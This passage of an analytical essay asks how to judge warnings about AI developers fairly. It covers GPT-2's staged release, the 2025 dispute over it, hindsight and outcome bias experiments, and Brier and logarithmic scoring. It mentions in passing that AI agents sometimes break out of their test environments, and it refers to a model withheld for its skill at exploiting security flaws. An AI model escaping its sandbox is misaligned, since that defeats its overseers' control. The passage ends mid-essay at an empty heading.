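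The directive is less suited to forecasts than SB 53. Its definition of reportable information (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal site) includes "reasonable suspicions", but covers future breaches only if they are "very likely to occur". It therefore doesn't cover an employee who sees a 5% chance that the company will break the law next year, but it does cover one who reports that the company is already breaking a safety law, even if the chance of an accident is only 5%.

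The business judgment rule gives a different kind of protection to directors who have to respond to a warning. Under the rule, American courts generally do not second-guess a company's decision merely because it went badly. The Delaware Supreme Court usually states the rule as it did in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), as a presumption that directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. A good result does not protect directors who fail that test. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no preparation, although the sale price was well above the market price.

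An employee who warned of a 5% chance of disaster could therefore keep her legal protection, and directors who studied the warning and rejected it could keep theirs even if the disaster happened. Neither result would show who had judged the risk better. Lawmakers made these tests lenient on purpose so that people wouldn't be afraid to speak up or make decisions. A court that protects a whistleblower has found only that a sensible person could have believed the warning, not that the evidence supported it.

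### Right for the wrong reasons

Suppose the board ignores the engineer's warning about the shared password, and a month later a thief bribes an employee to copy the model. Her prediction of a theft within the year has come true, but the theft didn't involve the password, so changing it as she advised would not have prevented the loss.

How much credit she deserves depends on the reason she gave. If she wrote only about the password, the theft is mostly a coincidence. If she wrote that the company treated security as a nuisance, and gave the password as one example, then an employee being able to copy the model unnoticed may be another, and the theft supports her. Someone who wants credit for a warning should state the general reason beforehand, because people can make almost any failure fit a general reason afterwards. Some early writing on AI safety raises the same difficulty on a larger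 scale, because it was right about the problem and wrong about the technology.

### When the warning prevents the harm

Now suppose the board changes the password in response to the warning, and nothing goes wrong that year. The warning then looks exactly like a false alarm. Its defenders will say it worked, but they would say the same if there had been no danger, so the quiet year doesn't show whether the warning prevented anything.

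A reviewer can start with records of what the company did in response. If nobody changed anything, the warning prevented nothing. If the company did change the password, its logs may show that strangers later tried the old one and failed, which would be strong evidence that the danger was real. The warning is also easier to judge if the warner said beforehand what would happen if the company acted and if it didn't.

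Companies that had the same fault and did not fix it offer the best comparison, but its strength depends on the probability given in the warning. If the warner had put the chance of theft that year at 50% for each of five such companies, the chance that all five would escape was only 1 in 32, so if none suffered a theft, the warning was probably exaggerated. If the warner had said 5%, the chance that all five would escape was 77%, so the absence of thefts is almost no evidence either way. Five companies are far too few to test a low-probability warning, so the evidence about the fault itself matters more than the count of thefts.

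### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text), but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI gave no probabilities. It called the decision an experiment, said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce its results.

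Many critics accepted that misuse was possible but disputed how much harm it would do and whether that harm justified secrecy. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, thought misuse would do little harm and secrecy would do a lot. He expected fake text, like Photoshop, to do little damage once everybody knew about it, and he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and stop sharing their work. He also judged the published samples too incoherent to be useful to a malicious user, citing a story about unicorns that seemed to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. According to a correction to the article, he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories, which weakened this part of his case.

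That same week, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton doubted that the precaution could work. He took the danger seriously, having trained a program in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he saw GPT-2 as ordinary progress that any of dozens of laboratories might match in a month or two, so he saw no benefit in withholding it. He also reported that another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. That would explain why OpenAI gave the warning, but it would not change the probability, the loss or the cost.

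Informed people disagreed. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai argued the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but said he was not ready to claim he knew whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* called the decision to withhold it justified, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

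In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of the model in steps and watching for misuse after each one. By August a version about half the full size was public. OpenAI said that month it planned to release the full model within months, but that misuse of the current version or a finding by one of its research partners could change the plan. This was good practice because critics knew in advance what evidence OpenAI would act on.

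The later evidence was mixed. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave text from the version already public. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model in November.

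The claim that people *could* misuse such a model was therefore sound, but the fear that they would misuse GPT-2 itself on a large scale was not borne out. Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, concluded five years later that every misuse it listed had happened, though mostly with far better systems, much later than expected and, so far, with less effect. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was mass-producing low-grade text to make money.

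Clark also thought that he and his colleagues had reasoned badly about who would do the harm. They had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do, but few groups had OpenAI's skill and money, and abuse spread only when the tools became easy enough for anyone to use. So even where the list was right, the reasoning behind it was partly wrong. OpenAI had studied how synthetic news articles compared with real ones, but according to Clark it had no experiment to support its fear of impersonation. Both fears eventually came true, but the one about news articles was better justified in 2019.

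There is an unusually good test of whether the delay prevented harm, because others released a copy of the full model while OpenAI was still withholding it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues trained this copy, which was the same size, at Brown University and published it in *OpenGPT-2*. If the delay had been preventing a surge in abuse, the surge should have followed that copy, or at the latest the full release in November, but nobody has pointed to one. The copy also partly supports Lipton's argument, although he had expected a rival within two months and it took about six.

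The enormous publicity around OpenAI's announcement may have put people on their guard against machine-written text. Zhang's theory was that this kind of technology loses most of its power once the public knows about it. If he was right, the warning may have done some good even though withholding the model did not. This remains a guess, because no one can observe what would have happened without the publicity.

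### The quarrel of 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new account of the decision. OpenAI said it used to imagine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, practising for the jump meant treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was how it had treated GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers make the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it. An earlier wording, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, had called the caution "disproportionate".

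Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected in public, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He asked, "What's the evidence this caution was 'disproportionate' ex ante?", meaning before anyone knew the outcome. He conceded that, in hindsight, immediate release would probably have been fine, but denied that this made it responsible given the information available in 2019. He added that none of the caution had rested on the idea of a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in steps was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current approach.

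OpenAI's 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. The company gave spam, fakes and impersonation as its reasons and did not mention a sudden jump to AGI. The announcement also gives some support to OpenAI's later account, because the company described the decision partly as a trial run for more serious cases. But "100% consistent" is too strong, because in February 2019 OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and the plan to release the model in steps came in May.

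Brundage is right that the harmless outcome cannot show that the caution was excessive. Mowshowitz agrees, writing that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight", and adds that a gradual release let OpenAI test the danger while it could still change course. But Brundage has not shown that the caution was proportionate either. He would need rough estimates of how likely the harm was and how large the loss would be, and some reason to think the delay would reduce that loss. OpenAI published neither estimate. Brundage also says that many security experts thanked the company, which shows that the decision had informed supporters, but it had informed opponents too.

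He worried more about the next decision. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as fearing a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". That would put the threshold for p close to 100%, which makes sense only if the precaution would do nearly as much harm as the disaster. His worry is compatible with Clark's lesson from the same episode, that strong claims need strong evidence, because a developer can reasonably act on a 5% chance and still expect whoever gives that estimate to explain how they reached it.

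Anthropic offered much more evidence in April 2026, when it kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that in one test on the Firefox browser, the company's previous model produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the new one produced 181. The new model also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case, a judgment he could make at once because the evidence was about what the model could already do.

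## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Willison could judge Anthropic's caution before anyone knew how it would turn out. People judge most warnings about AI developers later, when they already know what happened, and that knowledge can distort their judgment in two ways.

In the earlier example, an engineer found 300 employees sharing one password and put the chance of a theft at 5%. Suppose the board decided that fixing the fault would cost too much for a risk of that size, and thieves then stole the model. One journalist writes that a theft was bound to happen. She has raised the 5% after the event, which is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Another journalist accepts that the chance was 5% and that the precaution was too expensive, but still calls the decision bad because the model was stolen. This is outcome bias, and correcting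 the probability wouldn't remove it because he already has that right.

### A war in 1814

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The conflict could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. According to *Hindsight bias*, a summary on a LessWrong mirror site, four groups of students each heard that a different ending was the true one, and a fifth group heard no ending. Everyone then estimated how likely they would have thought each ending beforehand.

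The students gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had heard, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as other people who did not know the ending would. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that this is a fair test because those other people had exactly the same information apart from the ending, so the ending revealed nothing about what they knew.

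Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reran one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, gives the effect's average size as 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of the people who did not. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the same team found a smaller effect, 0.40 standard deviations, in a related experiment with 608 people on judgments about the future.

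Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment as Chen's team with 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12, which would put the typical informed person above only 55% of the others. The range printed beside that figure, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its topic and wording are so close to Seda's that the two may describe the same data.

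One failed replication does not cancel a successful one that was twice as large, and researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, from medical diagnoses to elections. But the mixed record does suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the story, the question and the people. It is therefore reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in public verdicts on AI companies, but not to dismiss a particular critic's verdict by assuming that hindsight bias produced it. An obscure war is also a poor model of an accident for which somebody might be to blame, and experiments on negligence come closer.

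### The bridge at Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, showed 76 Stanford University students slides and played them a half-hour recording. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge that ships don't use in winter. Ice or debris could catch under it, dam the river and cause a flood. An operator on duty all winter could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost about $1 million.

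American courts often judge negligence by comparing p × L with C, the same test used for whether a developer should delay a release. Lawyers call it the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%.

Some students played members of a city committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and the rest played jurors in a lawsuit. In the jurors' version, the city had not hired an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told the jurors to use only the information available when the city made its choice. The same six witnesses gave practically identical evidence in both versions. The river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge, and two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats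 broke loose.

To guard against hindsight bias, the judge also reminded half the jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

| Group | Wanted the operator, or blamed the city for not hiring one |
|---|---|
| Judged before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Knew about the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Knew about the flood and heard the instruction | 14 of 25 (56%) |

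About 57% of all jurors blamed the city for a choice that 76% of committee members would have made. The instruction made no measurable difference.

The numbers show that at least one side misjudged the risk, but not which. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. If so, the committee members were complacent, and knowing about the flood made the jurors' judgment more accurate. A critic of AI developers could fairly say that people who dismissed a warning in advance were complacent too. The city would still not be liable, because the law requires only the care that seemed reasonable before the accident.

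The students' estimates of the risk are less informative than their verdicts. Jurors who blamed the city put the yearly chance of a flood at 18% on average, and committee members who wanted the operator put it at 16%. In both groups, those who took the other side put it at about 7%. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then an estimate above or below 10% to match. Anyone who says today that a past disaster "was at least 50% likely" may be doing the same. If so, the number gives no information beyond the verdict.

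Professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave a criminal case to 84 German judges. Judges who knew what harm had followed thought it more foreseeable than judges who did not, and more of them found the defendant negligent. These judges were young, with one to eight years of trial experience, and earlier studies of judges had given mixed results. For experts in general, Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, cite an early analysis of many studies that found less of the bias in experts, and a later, larger one that found no such advantage.

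### The operation that fails

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling people the true probability of the outcome, so that hindsight could not distort their estimates of it. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The man recovers in one version of the case and dies in the other.

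Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the quality of the thinking behind a doctor's decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, far apart in a list of 15 medical cases. Across all the matched pairs, the students rated the success higher 44% of the time, the failure higher 9% of the time, and the two equally 46% of the time. Many who gave equal ratings said they had simply remembered their earlier answer.

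Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision to operate 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. People who read that it had failed still thought, on the whole, that operating had been the right choice, but they were much less sure.

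The gap also appeared among the 44 people who said that the outcome should not count. They gave 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. But they were a small minority. Most participants thought that the outcome should count, so they were not violating their own standard, which differed from the psychologists'.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

In ordinary life those participants would often be right to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey's students knew everything the doctor knew, but outsiders seldom know what a company knew. If they have little other evidence, a bad result is a reasonable sign of a bad decision.

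How much an outcome should change people's view of a developer depends on the probabilities. Suppose that half of all developers are careful about security and have a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. A break-in at one company raises the chance that it is careless from 50% to 83%, while a year without one lowers that chance only to 48%. It may therefore be reasonable to become much more suspicious of a company after a break-in, but not to become much more trusting after one quiet year. Once investigators have established from the company's logs what precautions it took, the break-in is no further evidence of how careful it was, and judging the company more harshly because of it is outcome bias.

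Outcomes can also teach people how large a risk is. If nobody knows how often AI agents break out of their test environments, one escape is important evidence about the next release. According to Roese and Vohs, what people learn from an accident should guide their plans, but it becomes a source of error when they use it to judge someone who had to decide without it.

### How the past comes to look obvious

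Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, each with its own causes. At the lowest level, people misremember what they said. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. The predictions people recalled were closer to the real results than the ones they had made.

Hindsight bias is a problem for anyone who wants to check a spoken warning. The people who heard Yudkowsky's predictions in 2024 all know by now that Anthropic changed its policy, so their separate accounts could agree because their memories have shifted in the same direction. A dated note from 2024 would be better evidence than the recollections of several honest witnesses.

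At the next level, the event seems to have been inevitable. People want to know why something happened, and once they have an explanation, they recall the facts that fit it more easily than those that don't. The bias is stronger when the explanation makes a better story. Surprising events can produce a strong bias, provided people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

At the highest level of hindsight bias, people believe that they personally could have foreseen the event. Those who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which excuses them, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it all along, which makes them look clever. After an accident at an AI company, its executives would therefore probably understate how foreseeable the accident was and its critics would probably overstate it, even if both groups are sincere.

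The feeling of having known an outcome all along can also make a person's next forecast worse. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who were told they had guessed correctly later rated themselves as better judges of people in general. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), calls this a form of overconfidence, in which a "seemingly surprise-free past" can lead to a future full of surprises. Someone who has been right once about an AI company may likewise overrate their own judgment, and their admirers may overrate it too.

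### What the biases do to warnings about developers

After an incident, people give too much credit to whoever warned of it and too much blame to the company. Both errors can come from overestimating how likely the incident had been. Suppose an engineer put the chance of a theft at 5%, the board weighed that risk, and the theft then happened. If people later believe the theft was nearly certain, they will credit the engineer with predicting it and blame the board for ignoring an obvious danger.

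Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants in total, on how outcomes affect blame. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river and spends the year's flood-protection money on their kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low and the workers are pleased. In the other, a sudden storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths thought the farmer had less reason to feel safe, so they found her more negligent and therefore blamed her more. A developer that spends its security budget on a new product is in much the same position.

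Most people do not defend this difference when they notice it. When Kneer and Skoczeń showed participants both endings side by side, about 80% gave the two farmers nearly the same probability of a flood. However, about half thought the unlucky farmer deserved more punishment, perhaps because punishment is also meant to deter others. A reader can therefore think that a company should pay for the damage it caused without thinking that it should have foreseen the damage.

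Hindsight can lead people to judge those who gave no warning just as harshly. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) describes how an Italian court in 2012 sentenced a group of experts to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeal court reversed the decision, according to *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022). Conklin also cites an American court that in 1931 penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the crash of 1929. The judge wrote that it had been common knowledge that a crash was "almost sure to occur", but if investors had widely expected a crash, share prices would already have been lower.

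When no harm follows, the bias works the other way. Participants in *Moral Hindsight*, a set of experiments on moral dilemmas, judged an action more acceptable when they knew that no harm had followed than when they did not know the outcome. Similarly, a company that ignored a warning and escaped harm looks sensible, and the person who gave the warning looks like a crank. This is the more common injustice for low-probability warnings. If the engineer's 5% estimate is accurate, the bias will work against her in 19 cases out of 20.

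Public opinion of AI warnings shifted from dismissal in 2024 to vindication in 2026. Some of that shift was fair, because the incidents of 2026 were new evidence about what AI agents can do. But a warning from 2023 rested on the same evidence in both years, so opinion on whether it was justified should hardly have changed.

### Telling people to resist hindsight

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it mostly fails. Kamin and Rachlinski's instruction had no effect, and they cite earlier studies in which alerting people to the bias, urging them to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers had not worked either. Conklin describes a similar failure with mock jurors in patent cases.

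Two studies are partial exceptions. In a study of lawsuits against auditors that Conklin reviews, a neutral description of hindsight bias did not reduce it, but a stronger one that called the use of later information "inappropriate and unfair" did. Conklin tested giving the warning *before* people read the facts. He asked 132 people how likely it was that a defendant's behaviour would lead to an injury, in a case about either a political rally or a practical joke. The average answer was 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it. But no group judged the behaviour without knowing about the injury, so nobody can tell whether 41.9% was about right, too high or too low.

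### Arguing for the opposite outcome

Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently has much better support. Arkes and colleagues reported in 1988 that doctors who were given a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis showed less hindsight bias if they first wrote down a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instruction failed because jurors only had to imagine other outcomes, not write them down.

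Trying to think of too many alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. People who have to come up with ten ways a disaster might not have happened find it difficult, and may take the difficulty as a sign that the disaster was inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend listing two or three at most.

It is unclear whether the method works on judges, because the two reviews give conflicting accounts of the same 1997 study. Roese and Vohs list it among the successes, while Conklin reports that the exercise made no difference to the judges who took part. Kneer and Skoczeń got good results with ordinary people simply by presenting both endings of the farmer's story and then saying which one had happened. The effect of the ending on blame fell by about half, from 0.94 to 0.48 standard deviations, and its effect on the perceived chance of a flood was no longer detectable.

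Someone judging a warning about a developer could do this in a few minutes. They would write down two reasons the shared password might have gone unnoticed for another year if there had been a theft, or two ways a thief might easily have found the password if the year had passed without one.

### Rebuilding what people knew at the time

The most effective remedy in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments was to give participants the original probability. Participants were told that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. Those who knew about the deaths and those who knew there had been no flood then gave similar probabilities and found the farmer about equally negligent. Participants still blamed the farmer more when they knew about the deaths, but the difference was about half as large as without the expert's estimate. More than half the participants still put the chance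 above 5%.

Asking participants for their own estimate before revealing the ending helped much less. Making an unbiased guess first apparently does not stop people from revising it later.

In a real dispute, nobody supplies the true figure, and an expert who works it out after the accident may have hindsight bias too. The best substitute is a figure written down beforehand, such as one in a company's internal risk assessment or a warner's dated forecast. Where none exists, a reviewer can still arrange the documents by date and ask what each person could have concluded on each day. The experiments don't test this procedure directly, and one weakness is that whoever chooses the documents knows the outcome. A reviewer of the password case who collects only the memos about passwords will make the theft look easy to foresee. The file should contain every security complaint the board received that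 month, including those about problems that never caused harm.

### Hiding the outcome

People can't be biased by an outcome they don't know, so hiding the outcome is in principle the only complete cure. The committee members in the Duluth experiment judged without knowing it, but this is hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

Some lawyers have proposed splitting trials, so that a jury decides whether the defendant was careless before it hears about any injury. Conklin reports that defendants win more often in split trials but that studies disagree about whether the split reduces hindsight bias. Jurors can infer from the trial itself that an accident happened, and they may see the plaintiff arrive in a wheelchair. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest a more modest version for medical cases, in which an expert writes a report using only the information the doctor had at the time. They concede that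 this would be impossible in a famous case.

Warnings about AI can also be judged without knowledge of the outcome only when the case is little known. An editor could give assessors a mix of old warnings, some followed by little-known incidents and some not, and remove the outcomes and perhaps the names of the warners and companies. This would not work for the break-in at Hugging Face, because any assessor who understood the technical evidence would already know what happened.

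For warnings that are still open, however, nobody knows the outcome yet. An independent panel could review the evidence today for the 80% forecast about Anthropic's security and publish its assessment of how well the evidence supports that figure before the end of 2027. Its members might well change their minds after learning the result, but their original assessment would remain on record.

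## Scoring the whole record, not only the disasters

Even a careful assessment of one forecast, such as the 80% forecast about Anthropic's security, gives readers little reason to trust or distrust the forecaster's next one. To judge the next one, they need many of the same person's predictions, including those forgotten because nothing happened, and a rule for scoring them together.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

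The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. It is the average of the squared gaps between each prediction's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a blogger and an auditor each estimate the likelihood of the same 20 possible security incidents at AI developers. The blogger gives every incident a 90% chance and the auditor gives every incident 30%. Six of the incidents occur.

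| Brier score on | Blogger (90%) | Auditor (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| the 6 incidents that occurred | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| the 14 that did not | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| all 20 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

The auditor's record as a whole is far better than the blogger's. But a journalist who looked up only the six incidents would conclude that the blogger had predicted them all and that the auditor had been complacent.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the chance they actually believe. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) rearranges this as p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is luck, which no forecaster can control. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 30%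 therefore expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.57 by saying 90%. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The gap without squaring is not proper, because the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%, and so would do best by denying the risk.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. The blogger scores 1.64 and the auditor 0.61. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Anyone who gave it 0% gets an infinite logarithmic score, which later successes cannot lower.

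Neither score means much without a comparison, because some questions are easier than others. In the desert town where it rains on 3% of days, a person who says 3% every morning scores about 0.03 without checking the weather. Likewise, anyone who knew that 30% of such incidents occur could have matched the auditor's 0.21 by answering 30% every time. She was well calibrated, but she has not shown that she can tell which companies will have the incidents. A fair comparison is with other people who answered the same questions, or with the base rate.

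### The forecaster's dilemma

If the public checks forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster's score is effectively (1 − q)², where q is the probability she gave the disaster and a lower score is better. The best score then comes from saying 100%, whatever she believes, so she looks wiser after a disaster if she exaggerated than if she gave her honest probability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its name. More generally, a proper score stops being proper once the weight of each case depends on how the case turned out.

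Their simulation shows how large the effect can be. It drew 10,000 numbers, which one can picture as daily temperatures above or below the average. Each number had a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. A "perfect" forecaster always predicted the knowable part. A second forecaster always predicted the average. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a huge error when only 5% of the numbers exceed 1.64.

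| Average error | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best one on the extreme days, because most extreme numbers result largely from the part nobody could foresee. When the number turned out to be 2, the perfect forecast had averaged 0.67 and the extremist's 3.17, so the extremist was closer, even though the perfect forecaster had used everything anyone could know. If the outcomes had been almost entirely foreseeable, the perfect forecaster would have won on the extreme days too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events in which luck plays a large part, such as a theft that depends on whether a thief happens to try a password.

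### Why to group by forecast

Starting from what happened and asking who predicted it can make even an excellent forecast look faulty. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with grocery sales. Suppose a supermarket has an excellent forecast of the average number of each item it will sell tomorrow. If the manager later picks out the items that sold none, the forecast will have been too high for every one of them, because any item with some chance of selling has a forecast above zero. The forecasts for the best-selling items will mostly have been too low.

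The manager can instead test the forecasts by collecting all the items with a forecast of five and checking whether they sold five on average. This test is useful because the shop knows the forecast, but not the sales, when it orders the stock.

The auditor's 30% also looks much too low if we consider only the six incidents that occurred, and too high if we consider only the 14 that didn't. Any probability between 0% and 100% would look wrong in the same two ways. When we group predictions by the probability given, six of her 20 predictions of 30% came true, which is exactly the rate she predicted. The blogger's predictions of 90% also came true 30% of the time.

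Grouping by outcome can still show whether a forecaster is able to tell wet days from dry ones. The rain forecaster who warned before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones evidently can. But a reader needs both figures to see this, and even together they don't show whether the stated probabilities are right. As *Forecaster's Dilemma* points out, forecasts can separate the cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, someone could say 4% before every wet day and 2% before every dry one.

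People who care mainly about disasters can still give them extra weight without falling into the trap. They can ask every forecaster, on every occasion, for the probability that the loss will exceed each of several high thresholds, and then compute Brier scores for all the answers, whether or not a disaster followed. When Lerch and colleagues scored their simulation this way, the extremist fell back to last place with 0.575. But the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, and the one who knew only the long-run averages scored 0.019. Even the best forecaster seldom has a strong sign that a rare event is coming, so it is hard to distinguish skill from knowledge of the base rate using a score that concentrates on rare events.

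### Economists who called the extremes

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), business-school researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that accurately predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Fang explained in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal often do.

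In an invented example, 10 of 100 new products become hits. Test audiences love 8 of the 10 hits, but also 27 of the 90 flops. A careful forecaster gives each loved product about a 23% chance of becoming a hit and every other product about 3%, and so never predicts a hit. An overconfident forecaster predicts a hit, at 90%, whenever the audience loves a product, and agrees with the careful one about the rest. He "called" 8 of the 10 hits and may well become famous for it, but his Brier score is 0.24 against the careful forecaster's 0.08 (lower is better). He would have done better giving every product a 10% chance, which scores 0.09.

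Denrell and Fang reported that two laboratory experiments were consistent with their model. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, the participants who made the wild predictions were those who tolerated risk and did not mind standing apart from the group.

*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes how they also used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, in which about 50 economists gave forecasts every six months. They took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005, counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, and compared each economist's success at predicting extremes with their overall accuracy. Those who were better at predicting extremes were less accurate overall, and the one who correctly predicted the most extremes had "by far, the worst forecasting record". Sung Won Sohn raised his forecasts of growth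 and inflation for 2005 after visiting a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and he ranked first. In the previous two rankings, he was 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Keohane's main example is Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 of the American housing crash. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 for all of 2009, but it ended the year near $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. Keohane picked these misses to make a point, and Roubini's whole record would include both his successes and his failures.

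A reviewer on the investors' blog Daily Speculations objects that the study covers only three years, which is a fair criticism, since one unusual stretch of the economy could have decided who looked good. The reviewer also complains that the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between calling extremes and average error, is partly built in, because people who often stray from the average will have larger errors. But this mostly restates Denrell and Fang's own argument that the habit that produces the famous successes also produces the errors.

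Bold forecasters may also have good judgment but a reason to exaggerate. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel and noted recent work suggesting that professionals may gain from making more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered. An economist who agrees with everybody gets no attention even when right. Campaigners could have the same incentive, so one who publicly says 90% may be giving a much higher probability than he would bet on.

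### Whether the result carries over to AI

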